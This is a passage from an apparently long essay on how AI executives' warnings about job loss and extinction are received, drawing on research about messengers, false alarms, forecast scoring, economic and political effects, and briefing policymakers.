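Anthropic's history makes the delay harder to interpret. Twelve days earlier, the Center for AI Safety had published a statement in which it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build what it warns about. The statement's organisers pointed out that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web. The case resembles that of the climate scientist with the jet, except that these critics believe the warning and object to the behaviour. Attari's findings suggest that a speaker can repair this kind of damage by changing his conduct, but the reformed researchers in her work had changed permanently, and a six-week delay looks more like a temporary exception.

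Like Anthropic, OpenAI has given something up. It said it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, TechSpot reported. For young people, such decisions may matter more than anything executives say. Stewart and Tanner (2026), in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*, argue that young Americans' trust depends on protections for workers, creators and the environment. If so, a voluntary delay, which the company can end at any time, won't do much to earn that trust.

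### Experiments that change the messenger

Very few researchers have given people the same message about AI from different speakers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did so in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a study of 2,142 Americans. Four groups read a short text on AI and the environment, and a control group read nothing. The text was either positive (AI saves energy in buildings) or negative (AI uses as much energy as some countries), and it came from either a scientist or a news outlet.

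The content of the texts had a large effect, but the messenger hardly mattered. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive texts raised people's expectations of AI's environmental impact by about 21 points and the negative ones lowered them by 29. The negative text lowered them by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. Only one outcome, interest in buying a refrigerator with AI, differed significantly between messengers, and with so many outcomes this could easily be chance.

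This doesn't show that any speaker is as good as any other. The journalists were reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Neither speaker stood to gain from the message, and energy use is a less contested topic than extinction. If the five groups were equal in size, though, about 860 people read each messenger's version, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.14 standard deviations.

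In their experiment on job loss, Golin and Rauh similarly found no significant difference between attributing the figure to Oxford economists and attributing it to ordinary people. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a British study of home heating in which the framing of the message mattered but the choice among four messengers didn't.

Neither AI experiment included a company head, and no published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether the same forecast came from an AI executive or someone else. The nearest evidence is from Engagious' focus groups, but their second script replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack instead of attributing the same warnings to another speaker.

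To test this properly, researchers would show four groups of people Amodei's forecast about jobs, attributed to him, an economist, a union leader or no one, and tell half of each group that the speaker wants a tax on AI companies. Supporting that tax would go against Amodei's interests but not the union leader's. The researchers should ask everyone again a month later, because by then whether a forecast came from *Fortune* or a gossip columnist no longer affected the opinions of Hovland and Weiss's students.

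## What happens when a warning does not come true?

Even a trusted speaker will sometimes warn of things that don't happen, and may have been right to do so. Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on preparing for mass layoffs, and that this would save $100 billion if the layoffs came. Preparing pays when the probability of the event, p, is greater than the cost divided by the avoidable loss:

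p > 10 / 100 = 10%

Under what forecasters call the cost-loss rule, a government should prepare for an event if doing so would save more on average than it costs. Suppose preparing costs $10 billion and would save $100 billion if the event happened. If the probability is 15%, the government should prepare, because it would save $15 billion on average. After 20 such warnings, it would have spent $200 billion and saved about $300 billion, but the public would have heard about 17 false alarms.

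The avoidable loss includes only the damage that preparation would prevent. If the programme had an even chance of working, it would save $50 billion on average if the layoffs came, and the threshold would rise to 20%. A critic can therefore accept an executive's 15% forecast and still reject his proposal.

The rule is less useful for extinction. The loss is so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify nearly any precaution, and nearly every justified warning will be a false alarm. Nobody can tell a 0.01% chance of extinction from a 0.001% chance, so the rule can't be used to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

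### Crying wolf about tornadoes

The best evidence on false alarms outside the laboratory comes from American tornado warnings, because no tornado follows about three quarters of them. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, even after accounting for how strong the tornadoes were and how much notice people had. But casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings.

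Within a month of a tornado warning, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people in the area what they had done (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). People in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. In the researchers' model, the odds of taking action were about 18% lower when that share was ten percentage points higher.

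Most people hardly noticed the false alarms. Almost two thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas had been false. It's hard to see how people could lose faith because of false alarms they hadn't noticed, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their result.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern US across four surveys and did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. On average, 87% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false alarms, though respondents guessed 39%. The actual rate did not predict whether they had acted on a past warning. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, slightly more likely to have acted. However, about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent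 warning had been false, so the results may not apply to places with more accurate warnings.

Lim and colleagues also found that people reported much more relief and gratitude when a tornado didn't come than during the warning, and no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, though 44% said it would make them more critical.

An AI executive shouldn't count on the same gratitude. A family loses perhaps half an hour in the basement to a false tornado alarm, whereas a student who gives up a career because of a mistaken forecast loses years. Also, few people suspect the weather service of profiting from tornadoes. Even so, some people resent false tornado alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, but 35% described a warning given without good reason, and a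 few of those thought that officials had lied.

### Probabilities on an icy road

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect of false alarms in a controlled experiment where 354 students ran an imaginary company that salts a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a frost brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of frost was above 20%.

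Most of the students had a computer aid that advised them when to salt. The researchers set it to issue that advice at different probabilities of frost for different groups. The last column below is the total a student would have paid by always following the advice over the game's 60 nights:

| Aid advises salting from | Warnings | False alarms | Frosts missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
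| 10% chance of frost | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

The best setting, 20%, gave false alarms 64% of the time. The aid with the fewest false alarms cost the most to follow, because it missed 11 of the 18 frosts.

*Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015) reports that students followed the advice less and made worse decisions when 68% of weather warnings were false than when 64% were. The researchers called this the first controlled evidence of a cry wolf effect in weather decisions, though the effect was moderate. Lowering the false alarm rate from 64% to 60% made no significant difference.

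Students who were also told the probability of frost followed the advice more and made better decisions than students who got the advice alone. They also trusted the forecasts a little more, with an average rating of 2.7 against 2.5 on a six-point scale.

When leaders warn people to prepare for job loss without giving a probability, the leaders are choosing how likely the loss must be before people act. Suppose an office worker could take a $10,000 course that would save her $40,000 if AI eliminated her job. She should take it if she thinks the chance of that is above 25%. A colleague who could take the same course for $4,000 should do so above 10%. If the chance is 15%, an executive who tells both to retrain gives the first worker bad advice. If he instead gives them the probability, each can decide, and neither has much reason to feel deceived if the jobs survive.

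The students played 60 rounds and learned the outcome after each, but no one gets that much feedback on forecasts about AI and jobs. A speaker whose first forecasts are unreliable may also not regain trust. In an earlier version of the game, students who began with unreliable forecasts rated the later, better ones as less trustworthy than did students who saw the good ones first.

### When preparation hides the danger

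In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza, or swine flu. The next month Britain's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, told the health service to plan for up to 65,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case. The figure was a planning scenario with no probability attached, but newspapers put it in their headlines. By the following spring, 457 people in the UK had died. Deirdre Hine's official review in 2010 judged the response proportionate, while a committee of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of causing an unjustified scare.

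The claim that preparation made the outcome mild is a weak defence here, because the virus was less deadly than planners had feared and the vaccine arrived only in the autumn. The cost-loss rule is a better defence, since officials had to order vaccine before they knew how bad the virus was.

The case that preparation prevented disaster is stronger for the millennium bug. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored years as two digits, and when little broke on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the experts had invented the danger. Yet some countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, and only that comparison shows that some of the money spent on repairs was probably wasted.

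If governments impose mandatory testing and no AI system causes a disaster, there may be no untested case to compare against, so Amodei could credit the tests and his critics could say the danger was never real. He can make that argument easier to settle by saying in advance what he expects to happen with and without testing, and what the tests should find. His warning gains support if evaluators keep catching models with dangerous abilities before release, and it should lose credibility if they catch none for several years.

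### The radiologists who kept their jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. According to The New Republic, he added, "It might be 10 years," but people who repeat the forecast often leave this out. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy*, for example, quotes him with an ellipsis in place of those words.

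About a decade ago, people heard that radiology was finished as a profession. The number of active radiologists in the US has since grown by about 10%, and employers can't find enough of them, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

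Mousa gives several reasons. AI models that beat doctors on benchmarks did worse in hospitals that had not supplied their training data. Regulators and insurers were reluctant to let software work without a doctor. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. When hospitals switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s, scans became faster and doctors ordered far more of them, so a better tool can leave radiologists with more work.

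Hinton's forecast was much more accurate on the narrower question of whether AI could read scans. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds doctors' performance. In September 2026, 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* announced an expert-level, general-purpose imaging AI under a headline that begins "Hinton was wrong!"

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the 2016 talk, separates Hinton's prediction about image analysis from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what AI could learn to see, but the advice also depended on how hospitals, insurers and regulators would respond. In 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This account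 understates his mistake, because telling people to stop training for a job is a claim about the whole job.

Critics still cite Hinton's remark about radiologists to dispute newer forecasts. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, used it to argue that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs. According to Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*, Huang did the same on a podcast, ending with "Guess what we're short of? Radiologists." Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasted the remark with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but Hinton was talking about the doctors, not the technologists who operate the scanners.

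Gans sees the radiologists' survival as good news for other workers, because their job looked so easy to automate. But American public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and no such rule protects a junior analyst or a paralegal. The case is good evidence that AI can be able to do a task without replacing the worker, but weaker evidence about how long entry-level office jobs will last.

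### Forty-seven percent

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne trained an algorithm on those labels and used it to score 702 occupations by the skills each required. Occupations that scored above 70% counted as high-risk.

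The 47% therefore measures exposure, the share of people working in occupations that machines might become able to do. Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance. Journalists and consultants still repeated the figure for years as a forecast that robots would take half of all jobs. The wording encouraged this misreading, since most people who hear that their job is at "high risk" within two decades will expect to lose it.

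US employers added more than 20 million jobs between 2013 and 2025. That contradicts the popular version of the forecast so far, although its two decades run until 2033. The estimate of exposure could still be accurate, even if no employer ever replaced a worker with a machine.

Exposure did help to predict which occupations would grow slowly. In a 2021 study of 21 countries that used a different measure of automation risk, Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD found that employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones between 2012 and 2019. Total employment rose in every country. Frey and Osborne's figure would have held up much better if readers had taken it to mean that these occupations would probably grow more slowly than others.

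### Keeping score

In 1950, the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to grade probability forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 15% chance scores 0.0225 (0.15²) if it doesn't happen and 0.7225 (0.85²) if it does.

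Return to the 20 warnings about layoffs, and suppose that 3 of them come true. These are the scores of four speakers who each give the same answer every time:

| Stated probability | Score when it happens | Score when it doesn't | Average over 20 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% ("it will happen") | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.7225 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| 0% ("it won't happen") | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |

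The speaker who said 15% gets the best score even though 17 of the 20 warnings were false alarms. In general, someone who believes the probability is p but says f should expect a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f equals p. Exaggerating a danger or playing it down therefore makes the expected score worse.

But the score doesn't measure what is at stake. The speaker who always said 0% comes a close second, at 0.15 against 0.1275, but a government that believed him would have lost $300 billion instead of spending $200 billion. A good scoring record is a reason to take a speaker's probabilities seriously, and the cost-loss rule then shows whether to act on them.

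A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Every January, an AI company could publish 20 probabilities for outcomes that can be checked against official data within the year, such as job postings for programmers or unemployment among recent graduates, and score them the next January. Long before 2030, this record would show how well its leaders understand the labour market.

A date and a promised review also limit what a speaker loses by being wrong. If Hinton had given a 60% chance that AI would outperform radiologists by 2021 and promised to report back that year, he could have explained his mistake before critics used it against him. His Brier score, where lower is better, would have been 0.36, compared with close to 1 for "completely obvious". Nobody appears to have tested whether a promised review protects a speaker's credibility, but it would at least stop critics from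 choosing when to raise the subject.

Gizmodo reports that early in 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expected AI to fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months. He later stressed that he had said tasks, not jobs. That is correct, but listeners are likely to confuse the two, as they did with radiology. The forecast period ends in 2027, and he could still say before then how he would measure "most" and "fully".

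### Warnings that come too late or too mild

Speakers who fear false alarms can fail to warn of real dangers. US forecasters set out to reduce false tornado alarms after a survey suggested that residents had stopped listening to the sirens. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that false alarms fell from 73% of warnings in 2011 to 70% in 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75% to 58%. Some of the missed tornadoes were very weak, which limited the extra danger, but the loss in detection was still large for a three-point drop in false alarms.

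Reassurance can be deadly. In March 2009, after months of small tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila, a civil protection official told residents the situation was favourable and agreed they could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter, but an appeal court later acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence. A large earthquake was unlikely, so a confident warning would probably have been a false alarm. The official could have said the chance was small but higher than usual, and reminded people how to prepare.

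Economists tend to underpredict downturns. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund found in 2001 that private forecasters predicted only two of the 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s a year ahead. A forecaster who stays near the average looks sensible in most years but misses sudden jumps. That is a reason not to treat the economists' median forecast of 6% unemployment after rapid AI progress as a ceiling, though it doesn't make Amodei's figure of 10–20% likely.

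People who reassure the public should give numbers and dates too. Suppose Huang put the chance of 10% unemployment by 2030 at 2%, and Amodei put it at 40% (both figures are invented). If unemployment stays below 10%, Huang's Brier score is 0.0004 and Amodei's is 0.16, where lower is better. If it reaches 10%, Huang's is 0.96 and Amodei's is 0.36.

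## What harm can a forecast do by itself?

A forecast can change what people do before anyone knows whether it was right. In one experiment, managers who heard that AI displaces workers planned to use less AI but also to hire fewer people. In other experiments, people who read that AI replaces jobs trusted democracy less than people who read that it creates them. There is much less evidence that forecasts steer students away from useful careers, damage young people's mental health or provoke violence.

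### Trust in democracy

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, started with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers accounted for respondents' politics, social background and attitudes to technology.

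The survey took place in April and May 2021, according to Tognetti (2026) in *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*. That was before ChatGPT and two years before the extinction statement, so the executives' recent warnings can't have caused the pessimism it found. The pessimism was also mild, with an average answer of 3.16 on a five-point scale where 3 is the midpoint, as *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* reports. The link with democracy could also run the other way, since people who already think their country is badly run may expect new technology to hurt them.

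To test for a causal effect, Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the US. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces human labour, others about one in which it creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. An earlier version of the paper found the same with 400 Americans, so the result has held up in larger samples and a second country.

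It isn't clear how large the effect is. Neither the paper's abstract nor the summary by the University of Vienna, where two of the researchers work, gives a figure. *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* calls the effect "very large" without giving a number. With about 600 people in each group, a difference of only 0.11 standard deviations would have been statistically significant, so significance doesn't rule out a small effect.

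The more serious weakness is that nobody read a neutral text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that trust in democracy averages 50 out of 100 among people who read nothing, 48 among those who read about job losses and 54 among those who read about new jobs. The experiment would find the 6-point gap between the last two groups but could not show that the warning lowered trust by only 2 points. An executive deciding whether to give a warning or stay silent should care about the 2-point drop, while the 6-point gap matters if the alternative is a cheerful promise.

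Battiston and colleagues did have a control group, and they found the opposite pattern for engagement. The optimistic statement made people less willing to sign a petition, while the pessimistic one didn't. Among people over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points, though this could be chance because the researchers examined many subgroups. One possible reason for the conflict is that their pessimistic politician promised to protect workers, which gave readers something to support.

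People can also lose trust in institutions and still want them to act. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, the 37.5% of respondents who expected AI to replace workers and do other economic damage tended to favour taxing and regulating it.

Granulo and colleagues suggest telling people that AI's effect on work is not predetermined and "can be shaped through democratic choices". The advice is sensible and resembles the efficacy statements that make fear appeals work better, but they didn't test it. The closest thing to a test is Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement, which called the future uncertain and also made people less willing to sign. Telling voters that they can decide the future is a different message, and someone should test it separately.

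Saying nothing does harm too, because voters can't take part in a decision about a danger they haven't heard of. If the layoffs came, people might well trust the government less for having kept quiet, though no experiment on AI has tested this.

### Hiring, spending and share prices

The best evidence that a forecast can affect the economy comes from an experiment on managers. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,000 managers in the US and Britain in November 2025 and showed each one a two-minute video chosen at random from three. One summarised research on how AI could displace workers, another summarised research on how it raises productivity, and the control gave general facts about AI companies.

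Managers who saw the video on displacement were less inclined to adopt AI or recommend it to others, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of them scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. The effect was larger than almost any effect on policy views in the experiments with the general public. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already liked AI and only 13% had expected it to displace workers.

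The video on displacement also lowered managers' plans to hire and keep staff by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect was larger among managers who had been planning to hire. Merritt and colleagues think the video led managers to put off changes of any kind. A simple wish to protect employees from AI should have raised plans to keep staff. A warning about job loss could therefore leave some people without jobs even if AI never replaces anyone.

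These were stated intentions, measured minutes after the video, and managers may forget the video by the time they have a vacancy to fill. The video also presented research findings, not an executive's forecast. And if a manager hires fewer junior analysts because she correctly expects AI to do their work, she may be sparing applicants a layoff a year later.

Fear of layoffs could also reduce household spending. The economist Nathaniel Hendren found in 2017 that people who learn they may lose their job spend less while they still have it. If a forecast led many households to do this, shops and restaurants would sell less and might cut staff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one household in five cut its spending by 2%. Total household spending would fall by about 0.4%, which could slow the economy but probably wouldn't cause a recession by itself.

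This mechanism is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether AI forecasts make households save more. The workers Hendren studied had learned something about their own jobs, which is much more alarming than an executive's remark about office work in general. Extra saving can also help the households that do it, even if it hurts the economy, because a family that loses its income is much better off if it has been saving for six months.

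Share prices react to forecasts faster than households do. In February 2026 Citrini Research, which publishes investment research, described a future in which AI had pushed US unemployment above 10% by 2028. Citrini called this a scenario, not a prediction. Shares in several companies that the scenario portrayed as losers, including DoorDash and American Express, fell when the markets next opened. Investors were also reacting to news about tariffs that day, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the scenario. A fall in prices isn't necessarily a harm either, because investors were right to sell if the scenario gave them good reasons to think the shares were overpriced.

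### What students choose to study

LeCun worries that students will skip college because of what they hear about AI. Enrolment figures don't show this so far. Total US enrolment grew by 1.0% in the autumn of 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects data from nearly all American colleges. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) reported that enrolment was flat a year later, as a sharp fall in master's students cancelled out gains at community colleges.

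What students choose to study has changed more. Computer science enrolment at four-year colleges fell by 8.1% in the autumn of 2025, the largest one-year drop for any major since at least 2020 (Independent on Saturday, *Fewer students choose computer science*). In the spring of 2026, enrolment in computer and information sciences was 8.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year colleges and 11.2% lower at two-year colleges, while enrolment in the health professions grew by 6–7% (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights*, 2026).

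The timing fits the idea that forecasts scared students away, since Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs came out in May 2025. But companies had also been hiring fewer junior programmers, as ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) pointed out, and students may have noticed that for themselves. *College students wary of the job market are changing course* (Gecker and Sanders, 2026) describes a business analytics student who began to doubt her plans because she could see for herself that AI could already do the basic statistics and coding she was learning.

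Students also aren't avoiding AI-exposed subjects in general. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, sorted degrees by how much of their graduates' typical work could be done with AI. Enrolment in the most exposed fifth was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in subjects such as engineering more than made up for the fall in computer science. Between 2024 and 2025, enrolment tended to grow less in more exposed subjects, but the trend narrowly missed statistical significance. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also cite a poll in which 42% of bachelor's students said AI had made them reconsider their degree, and 16% said they had already changed field. The pollsters didn't ask which way students had moved, so some may have switched towards AI.

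A forecast could plausibly influence these choices. *Opening the Black Box of College Major Choice* (Ersoy and Speer, 2022) found that students were drawn to a subject when they learned that its graduates were more likely to find work, while information about earnings had no effect. Amodei's forecast was about whether there will be jobs, the kind of information that mattered in that study. Two studies are now testing this directly, but neither has published results. *Adapting to AI* is a field experiment that gives undergraduates information about how AI has changed various occupations and links their answers to university records. *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices* does something similar with Chinese high school students, who are closer to the people LeCun has in mind.

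Hinton's remark about radiologists is the best test of a forecast used to steer people away from a profession. Some medical students took such talk seriously. In a British survey published in 2020, 49% of 484 medical students said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. In a Canadian survey a year earlier, about one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said anxiety about AI had put them off.

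Even so, the forecast probably didn't cause the shortage of radiologists that Huang often mentions. The profession has grown, but demand for scans has grown faster. Where training places are limited, losing some applicants doesn't necessarily reduce the number of doctors, as long as enough others apply. The forecast mainly harmed students who gave up a career they wanted.

Optimistic messages can mislead students too. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes Damia Sargent, who received a brochure in 2022 from a computer science college she had never heard of and enrolled several months later. Students who started a four-year degree that year graduated into a much weaker market for junior programmers. A credible warning in 2022 might have helped them, but if it had turned out to be wrong, it would have steered them away from a good career.

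### Distress among the young

In a Gallup poll, 31% of Americans aged 14 to 29 said they were anxious or angry about AI's development, up from 22% a year earlier, Angelo reported. But the poll didn't measure whether anyone was ill or unable to cope. It also can't show that forecasts caused the increase, because people that age have other reasons to dislike AI, such as its effects on art or schoolwork. LeCun himself said that only a small proportion of high school students were depressed about AI.

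Research on climate change makes his concern more plausible. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. Those who thought their government was responding badly tended to be more distressed. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that believing adults are doing nothing about a danger may hurt young people more than knowing about the danger does.

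If so, silence from AI leaders wouldn't help much. A sixteen-year-old who has read about extinction online won't feel better when executives stop mentioning it, and may feel worse if she takes their silence for indifference. Speakers can still choose where to make a forecast, and a minister can do more about a 10% chance of extinction than a classroom of teenagers can.

### Warnings and violence

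In April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, travelled from Texas to San Francisco and allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would cause human extinction and threatened murder. Separately, someone fired 13 shots into the house of an Indiana city councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a sign reading "no data centers". Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, described both attacks as part of a backlash against AI.

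Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He criticised both the "doomers" and people who promise a life of leisure, and he wanted the industry to explain how AI would benefit families. He also said several extreme predictions had not come true.

People who warn about extinction reply that they are asking for laws and treaties, not attacks. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, condemned the attack on Altman's home. They can add that one man's crime doesn't make a danger less real, and that Altman signed the extinction statement. An attack on one executive wouldn't stop other companies from building the same systems, so it makes no sense even for someone who believes the most alarming forecasts.

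Lehane's mechanism is plausible, since a person who believes that a few named people are about to kill everybody could persuade himself that violence is justified. But the main evidence for it is one alleged attacker's manifesto. The Indiana shooting is even weaker evidence, because the sign was about data centres, which people oppose for many local reasons, including electricity bills.

Experiments can't settle whether forecasts drive people to violence, because the effect would be far too rare. In the September 2026 Politico poll, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, which would be more than 40 million adults. If that belief drove only one in ten million of them to violence, there would be four or five attackers. No survey of a few thousand people could detect such an effect, though the attacks would be terrible for the victims. Almost everyone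 who holds this belief harms nobody.

Researchers know a little more about wording. In a 2014 experiment, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that mildly violent metaphors in political messages increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. A speaker can give the same probability of catastrophe without describing AI companies as enemies in a war. Milder wording wouldn't satisfy Lehane, who objects to some of the predictions as well as the tone.

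## How should forecasts be put to policymakers?

Officials need more from a forecast than the public does, because they have to decide how and when to respond. A labour minister who hears that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years also needs to know which measures would help, how long each takes to set up, what evidence should prompt her to start, and how sure the forecaster is and why.

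A forecaster who only tells a minister to watch the unemployment rate may be giving her a signal that arrives too late. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs takes 18 months to set up, and that AI starts to push unemployment up from 4.5% by 0.1 percentage points a month. Unemployment will reach 6.5% after 20 months. If the minister wants the scheme to be paying out by then, she has to start work in the second month, when the rate is only 4.7%. Sampling error alone can move the published rate that much from one month to the next, so she couldn't tell that AI had begun to raise it.

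### How officials respond to evidence

In theory, how far an official changes her mind should depend on how sure she was and how sure the forecaster is. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, she should move a fraction k of the way towards the new estimate:

k = v₀ / (v₀ + v₁)

Here v₀ is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of her own belief and v₁ is the variance of the new evidence. Suppose she expects 5% unemployment in 2030, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and an independent forecaster expects 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then k is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and she should move to 5.5%. If she wrongly treats the forecaster as being as sure as she is, k is 0.5 and she moves to 7.5%. If she is too sure of herself and puts her own standard deviation at 0.5, she moves only to 5.1%.

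In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville looked for such mistakes among 400 people, most of them at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops or headquarters. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme, saw invented study results that were better or worse than they had expected, and then assigned probabilities again.

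The officials initially expected larger effects than the researchers did, and with more confidence, although they knew less about the programmes. All three groups tended to revise their estimates more after good news than after bad, and they paid too little attention to margins of error. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six studies a typical participant would think a programme about 9% more effective than the evidence warranted, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Both biases were statistically significant in some of their analyses but not in others, so the exact sizes are doubtful.

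People responded better to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a confidence interval. An AI forecast has no sample size, but a speaker can say what each claim is based on, for instance payroll records covering millions of people for a claim about young workers, and one executive's judgement for a claim about 2030.

Officials may respond to uncertain evidence by funding more research rather than doing nothing. In another part of the experiment, participants divided real money between cash payments to families, school meals and further research. When the evidence on cash payments had wide margins of error, they gave 8.4 percentage points less to the payments and 5.7 points more to research. A speaker who admits doubt should therefore offer officials a way to reduce it, such as better data on hiring, alongside the larger measures.

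The best evidence that a briefing can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. In the first, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated the effect of a programme for young children and could pay to learn what a study had found. They were willing to pay, and on average they changed their estimates after seeing the results, more so for larger studies, though about a quarter did not change theirs. Mayors showed little sign of giving good news more weight, which conflicts with Vivalt and Coville, but the test was imprecise.

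In the second experiment, the researchers invited 881 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on reminder letters for taxpayers, and compared them with 937 mayors they didn't invite. The session covered studies showing that the letters work, and the mayors who came received a printed summary. About 38% of those invited attended. Attending raised the chance that a municipality was using the letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. Across all invited mayors, including those who didn't attend, the increase was about 4 points.

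That is a lasting effect for 45 minutes, and the evidence is much more persuasive than survey answers because the researchers checked what the municipalities did. But the mayors heard about a cheap solution to a problem they already had, not a request to spend heavily on a danger that might never come. AI leaders should therefore bring officials a measure they can adopt, with evidence that it works, and should not expect the same response to a forecast alone.

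Many officials also lack the background to question a forecast. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Of those surveyed, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. When asked about jobs in their community, 48% expected AI to reduce the number by 2050, and 17% expected it to increase the number.

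Republican and Democratic officials expected similar effects but wanted different policies, so convincing both parties that a forecast is right wouldn't make them agree on what to do. Both might support retraining, which 76% of all officials thought beneficial, but only 24% supported a universal basic income. An executive who combines a forecast of job loss with a call for a basic income gives most of these officials a reason to resist the forecast.

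### The 510,000 deaths

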